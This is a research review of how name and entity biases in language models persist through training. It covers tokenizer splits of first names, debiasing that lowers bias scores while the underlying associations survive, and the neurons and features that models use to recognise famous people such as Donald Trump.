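A high correlation can hide an improvement, because it stays at 1 if every bias shrinks by half, and the size of a bias matters more to an applicant than its rank among other biases. When the researchers gave Llama 3 8B a prompt with 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes, chosen to focus on the most biased occupations, the average bias fell from 27.79% to 15.13%, but the correlation was still 0.91. The same caution applies to Steed and colleagues' correlations, and to Ladhak and colleagues' finding that adapters halved the invented nationalities without changing which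 names led to them.

When the wording settled whom the pronoun referred to, turning the task into a multiple-choice question cut the bias in Llama 3 8B from 27.73% to 7.30%. When either answer was possible, the bias rose slightly, from 46.01% to 48.69%. Wang and Song saw a similar pattern with celebrities' full names, so a good test of whether a correction lasts should include texts where the name is the only clue to the answer.

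Changing the prompt helped some models much more than others. One method replaces the loaded words with neutral placeholders, asks the question, then asks again with the original words. It lowered the average bias in Llama 3 8B to about 6% and the correlation to 0.69, but in Mistral and Falcon the correlation stayed above 0.9. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should correct the pre-trained model. This is reasonable given such stable biases, but they compared different uses of the same models and never corrected one to see whether the benefit carried over. They acknowledge that their correlations don't establish a cause.

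*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned different pre-trained models on different sets of instruction data, then measured the models' cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. Models with the same pre-training had similar patterns of bias, and the choice of instruction data had only a limited effect.

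This seems to conflict with the studies that traced models' political leanings and attitudes to countries mainly to instruction tuning. The content of instruction data may explain the difference. Many examples show how to handle political questions, but very few would correct a habit of judgement or a link between a nurse and "she". If so, instruction tuning could change a model's answers about Trump without changing its predictions about a stranger called Donald.

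*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which provides the broadest recent evidence, supports the same conclusion. It tracked social biases through more than 780 saved versions of models from several families, covering 25 mixtures of pre-training data. The biases appeared very early in pre-training, and their overall level remained stable through mid-training and post-training, although some types shifted slightly. Mid-training is in effect a large round of continued pre-training, so training a model on more text is unlikely to remove a bias by itself. But developers mostly choose mid-training text to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and a corpus written to weaken one particular association could work better.

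## What remains in the tokenizer and the model's internal representations

Further training changes a model's weights but normally not its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Training can also suppress an association without erasing it, as unlearning usually does. In either case, a name could keep some of its effects.

Most of the research on name bias in tokenizers and internal representations concerns what names suggest about gender and ethnicity. Only the work on how models recognise particular people deals with fame. None of these studies measured a model before and after continued pre-training, so they show what new text would have to change, but not whether it does.

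### One token or two

"Emily" and "Emilee" sound the same, but a tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole and cut "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". A common way to build a tokenizer is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair in a large text until the vocabulary is full. Common names therefore tend to become single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. The model learns a list of numbers for each token and works with those numbers instead of the letters.

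How a name is split into tokens depends on the model. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) points out that BERT has a single token for "Nancy", while RoBERTa and GPT-2 split it into "N" and "ancy". It adds that fine-tuning doesn't change how a model's input is split. The same should hold for continued pre-training if the developer keeps the old tokenizer, as is usual, but this is an inference that the paper didn't test. Training on new text can change the embeddings of "Emi" and "lee" and how later layers combine them, but the old tokenizer will still split "Emilee" into those two tokens.

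"Donald" is common enough that most tokenizers probably keep it as a single token, so splitting the name into pieces is unlikely to explain its link with Trump. With a single token, every Donald has the same input embedding, and the model can tell them apart only from the surrounding text.

### Which names get their own token

Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, against the tokenizers of 12 models. They found that 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. Even these counts are generous, because a name qualified if any of eight forms, which varied in capitalization and in whether a space came first, was a single token. In running text, a name is usually capitalized and follows a space. Llama's vocabulary has 9,131 of the names in at least one of the eight forms, but only 5,148 in the usual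 one.

Access to a single token was also uneven. The table covers 7,469 fairly common names with a clear gender and ethnic association.

| Names associated with | Single token in at least one tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white people | 47.2% |
| Asian people and Pacific Islanders | 46.4% |
| Non-Hispanic Black people | 17.6% |
| Men | 49.8% |
| Women | 25.7% |

Short names and common names were more likely to be single tokens, but this didn't account for all of the differences by gender and race. After adjusting for length and for how common a name was in the records, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's. The odds for names associated with Black people were 0.42 times those for names associated with white people.

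A weakness of the adjustment is that its records count people with each name, while developers build tokenizers from text. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted names in a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. The median white man's name occurred 13,593 times and the median white woman's 2,142 times. The higher frequency of men's names in text could explain much of the remaining gender gap.

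### Whether the split affects how a model judges people

Nayeem and Rafiei then looked for effects of the split inside the model. They formed 200 pairs of names, each with one name that was a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral and one that all three models split into two or three tokens. The two names had the same gender and ethnic associations and were similar in length and frequency. They set up their measure on half of the pairs and applied it to the other half.

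Each prompt presented a patient or an applicant for a fellowship, an internship or a loan, gave some evidence, and ended with "In one adjective, [name] seems". The researchers read the probabilities of a short list of adjectives from a middle layer, roughly as if the model had to answer before it had finished computing. A name's score was

score = Σ P(adjective) × weight,

summed over the list. The weights come from a sentiment dictionary and can range from −5 to 5. For the fellowship, "excellent" counts as 5.00, "promising" as 0.94 and "lacking" as −3.13. For the patient, a high score means greater concern, so "worried" counts as 4.06.

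The table shows the score of the single-token name minus the score of the split name. All columns except the last are from a middle layer.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Average | Average at the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Patient | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
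| Loan | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

The average gaps at the middle layer are all positive and statistically significant, but they come almost entirely from Qwen. Llama's gaps are less than a tenth as large, and Ministral's are close to zero. By the final output, the average gap is reversed for hiring and for the patient, and is no longer distinguishable from zero for the fellowship. An applicant called Emilee would therefore not necessarily do worse than one called Emily.

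To see whether such internal differences could affect a decision, Nayeem and Rafiei edited the models' internal states directly. They found the direction in those states that separates favourable adjectives from unfavourable ones. If h is the internal state at a name, d is that direction and α is the size of the push, they replaced the states of the two names in a pair with

h(single) + αd and h(split) − αd,

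and had the model choose between the two candidates. Then they reversed the pushes and compared the choice probabilities. The contrast between the two runs was 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama and 0.094 in Ministral. The choice moved in the expected direction for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama, and for 195 in Ministral. In Qwen and Llama, pushes in random or unrelated directions did less.

The models' choices evidently depend on this part of their internal state. But the researchers chose how much to alter it, so the experiment doesn't show that the natural difference between a whole name and a split one is large enough to change a choice.

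Nayeem and Rafiei also don't claim that splitting a name causes the gaps. They couldn't observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text. A name that occurs more often is more likely to get its own token, and the model also has more text to learn about it from.

They also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning, which is the comparison closest to retraining with an unchanged tokenizer. Llama's gaps hardly changed. In Qwen3-4B, the fellowship gap rose from 0.002 to 0.326, while the patient gap fell from 1.539 to −0.056. Part of Qwen's change may come from the measurement, because they used layer 32 for one version and layer 18 for the other. Even so, later training can probably change the effects of a split, though it can't undo the split itself.

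### Rare names and common names

Wolfe and Caliskan studied 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, four models from 2018 and 2019. Names that appeared more often in the training text, or in a reconstruction of it, were more likely to be single tokens. The rank correlation ranged from 0.630 in T5 to 0.835 in BERT.

They also tested how much the models adjust a name to its surroundings. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor", such as "I saw Taylor last week", and put each of the other names in its place. If wᵢ is the list of numbers that a model computes for the name in sentence i, then

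self-similarity = average of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs of sentences.

Self-similarity is the cosine between a name's representations in different contexts, so a name that context never affects scores 1. The correlation between a name's count and its self-similarity was between −0.523 and −0.763, depending on the model and layer, so context changed the representations of rare names less than those of common ones.

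This is mildly encouraging for "Donald", because a model that adjusts a name to its context has a way to distinguish people with the same name. But Wolfe and Caliskan removed contexts in which a full name referred to a public figure, such as Taylor Swift. A model may treat a name that is common in text mainly because of one man differently from a name that many people share.

Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had overfitted rare names, tying them too closely to the few sentences in which they occurred. Part of their evidence was that the representations of rare names seemed to move further from their starting point as the model processed them. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code, and after the correction there was no significant correlation between a name's rarity and how far its representation moved. The erratum doesn't affect the self-similarity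 results.

The evidence on bias was less consistent. In BERT, minority names that occurred more often were more strongly associated with pleasant words (correlation 0.492), but the correlation was −0.021 with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words. In GPT-2, it was close to zero with either list.

More mentions of a name don't necessarily reduce the stereotype attached to it. The more common a woman's name was, the more strongly BERT associated it with family rather than career (the correlation between a name's count and its association with career was −0.553).

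### Separating token length from ethnicity

Rare names, names the tokenizer splits and minority names overlap so much that it is hard to tell which property a model responds to. An and Rudinger grouped 686 names by ethnic association, gender and number of tokens, then compared groups that differed in only one of these. They fine-tuned BERT on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, where changing a person's name shouldn't change the answer. They generated millions of test questions with new wrong answers and recorded, for each name, how often the model chose wrong answers containing a given word. With the name Nichelle, for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers that contained "violent".

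Each name had a profile listing how often each word misled the model when that name appeared. If the model treated all names alike, a simple classifier would correctly identify which of two groups a profile came from about half the time. For most pairs of groups, the classifier was right almost every time. It perfectly separated Black women's names from white women's names when all of them were single tokens. It also separated names with different numbers of tokens when their gender and ethnic associations were the same.

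In BERT, ethnicity and token length each had an independent effect. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were weaker. An and Rudinger didn't match the groups on how often the names occur in text, so some of the apparent effect of token length may be due to rarity.

They also tried to remove the differences by fine-tuning BERT on a set of questions enlarged with copies that spread the names evenly across the groups, but the classifier could still tell the groups apart. They concluded that the differences come mainly from pre-training. They left open whether balancing the names in the pre-training text would work better.

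Tokpo and colleagues had much more success with swapped copies in fine-tuning, but they measured success by how far a prediction moved when the gendered words changed. An and Rudinger instead used a classifier, which can separate two groups by small but consistent differences. Their fine-tuning may therefore have shrunk the differences without eliminating them.

Demographic effects have persisted in somewhat newer models. Bhetwal and colleagues tested five models from 2024 (they mention six in the abstract but report results for five). Gender had the largest effect of any name property. Moving a typically male name from first to second place multiplied the odds that a model chose the first name by 1.28 to 2.20. The preference for whiter names was less general, since Llama and Gemma had a slight preference in the opposite direction.

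Bhetwal and colleagues found no sign that the number of tokens in a name affected the models' choices. This is weak evidence against an effect, because they drew the names from the 500 most popular for each gender and decade. Tokenizers probably leave many of those names whole, so token counts may have varied little.

### How a bias score can fall while the pattern survives

An experiment on word embeddings shows why a single score can be misleading. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined embeddings that other researchers had treated to remove gender bias. A word's embedding is the same in every sentence. The usual measure of a word's bias was

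bias(w) = w · (he − she),

which is positive when the word's numbers point more towards "he" than "she". One treatment subtracted the gender component from every word that ought to be neutral, which brings the bias score to zero by construction.

The subtraction has little effect on how similar neutral words are to one another. If g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and w and v are two words, then after the treatment

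w′ · v′ = w · v − (w · g)(v · g).

If "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a component of 0.2 in the female direction, removing those components lowers their similarity by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and sorted them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 99.9% accuracy before the treatment and 92.5% after it. With a second treatment, which changed how the embeddings were trained, accuracy was 85.6%. As in Hall Maudslay and colleagues' experiment, a classifier could still identify the original associations, with 88.9% accuracy for the first treatment and 96.5% for the second. With both treatments, men's first names kept a stronger association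 with career words, and women's with family words.

Training might similarly lower the probability of "Trump" after "Donald" but leave the model's representation of "Donald" close to those of "Republican" and "White House". This is only an analogy, because current models compute a new representation of a word in every sentence. But Tokpo and colleagues saw something similar in BERT, where one treatment lowered a bias score but left gender associations almost as easy to recover as before.

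### How a model recognises a famous person

The most direct evidence on fame comes from attempts to find the parts of a model that respond to a particular person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for single neurons that do this, where a neuron is one of the many small units in each layer. They used 200 well-known people and places and gave the models short phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They then ranked every neuron by

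stability = (average activation)² / standard deviation of the activation,

measured at the end of the name and scaled against the neuron's response to 399 generic prompts. A neuron ranks high if it responds strongly to the name whatever else the phrase is about.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Reversing and amplifying the signal of the neuron for Barack Obama lowered the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing a neuron had a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 people and places.

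They also tried the reverse, replacing a name in a question with "X" and switching on the matching neuron. They used 109 questions for which the model had a correct answer among its five most likely next tokens when the name was present. A correct answer was still in the top five for 63.3% of the questions when they used the matching neuron, compared with 1.8% when they used the neuron for something else. They chose the signal strength separately for each name, which may have inflated the result. The evidence was weaker in the other models, so many models may not store a famous person's identity this compactly.

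Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and the neurons remained stable through instruction tuning. Teaching a model how to respond thus seems to leave this kind of recognition in place, but Yona and colleagues didn't test continued pre-training.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports internal features in Gemma 2 2B that separate known from unknown names across several types of entity, most clearly from about layer 9 onwards. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, features of this kind, such as those for Michael Jordan, can switch off a model's default tendency to decline to answer.

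A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes what happens when such a signal attaches to the wrong person. Boosting the features for Michael Jordan while the model read about an invented Michael Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely prediction. This experiment induced entity-name bias artificially, so it shows that a misplaced signal can cause the error, but not that a shared first name is enough to misplace it. Wang and Song's results suggest that a shared first name usually isn't enough in current models, at least when a different surname follows.

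Models can also use context to distinguish entities that share a name. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied names that refer to more than one thing, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. They scored how well a model's representations of each entity clustered together and stayed apart from those of other entities. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 by layer 8. Sharing the single token "Georgia" therefore didn't prevent the model from separating the two, because its early layers used the surrounding text.

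Donald is a different kind of case. Sakata and colleagues measured a name's ambiguity as

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of its mentions that refer to bearer i. A name divided equally between two bearers scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. If 99% of the mentions refer to one bearer, it scores only 0.06, so the measure counts a name as almost unambiguous just where grounding should be strongest. They also left out anyone with fewer than five mentions in their data. A private person called Donald has no established cluster for the model to place him in, and their results don't show whether it would place him with Trump.

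Yona and colleagues' method could help to find out, although they measured responses at the end of each name they studied, such as "Donald Trump". A researcher could record how strongly the neuron for Trump responds to "Donald" alone in the best-friend sentence and in the CNN prompt, before and after continued pre-training. If the response fell only in the best-friend sentence, the new text would have taught the model to separate the two men. If the surname disappeared from the output but the neuron responded as before, the training would probably have hidden the link without weakening it.
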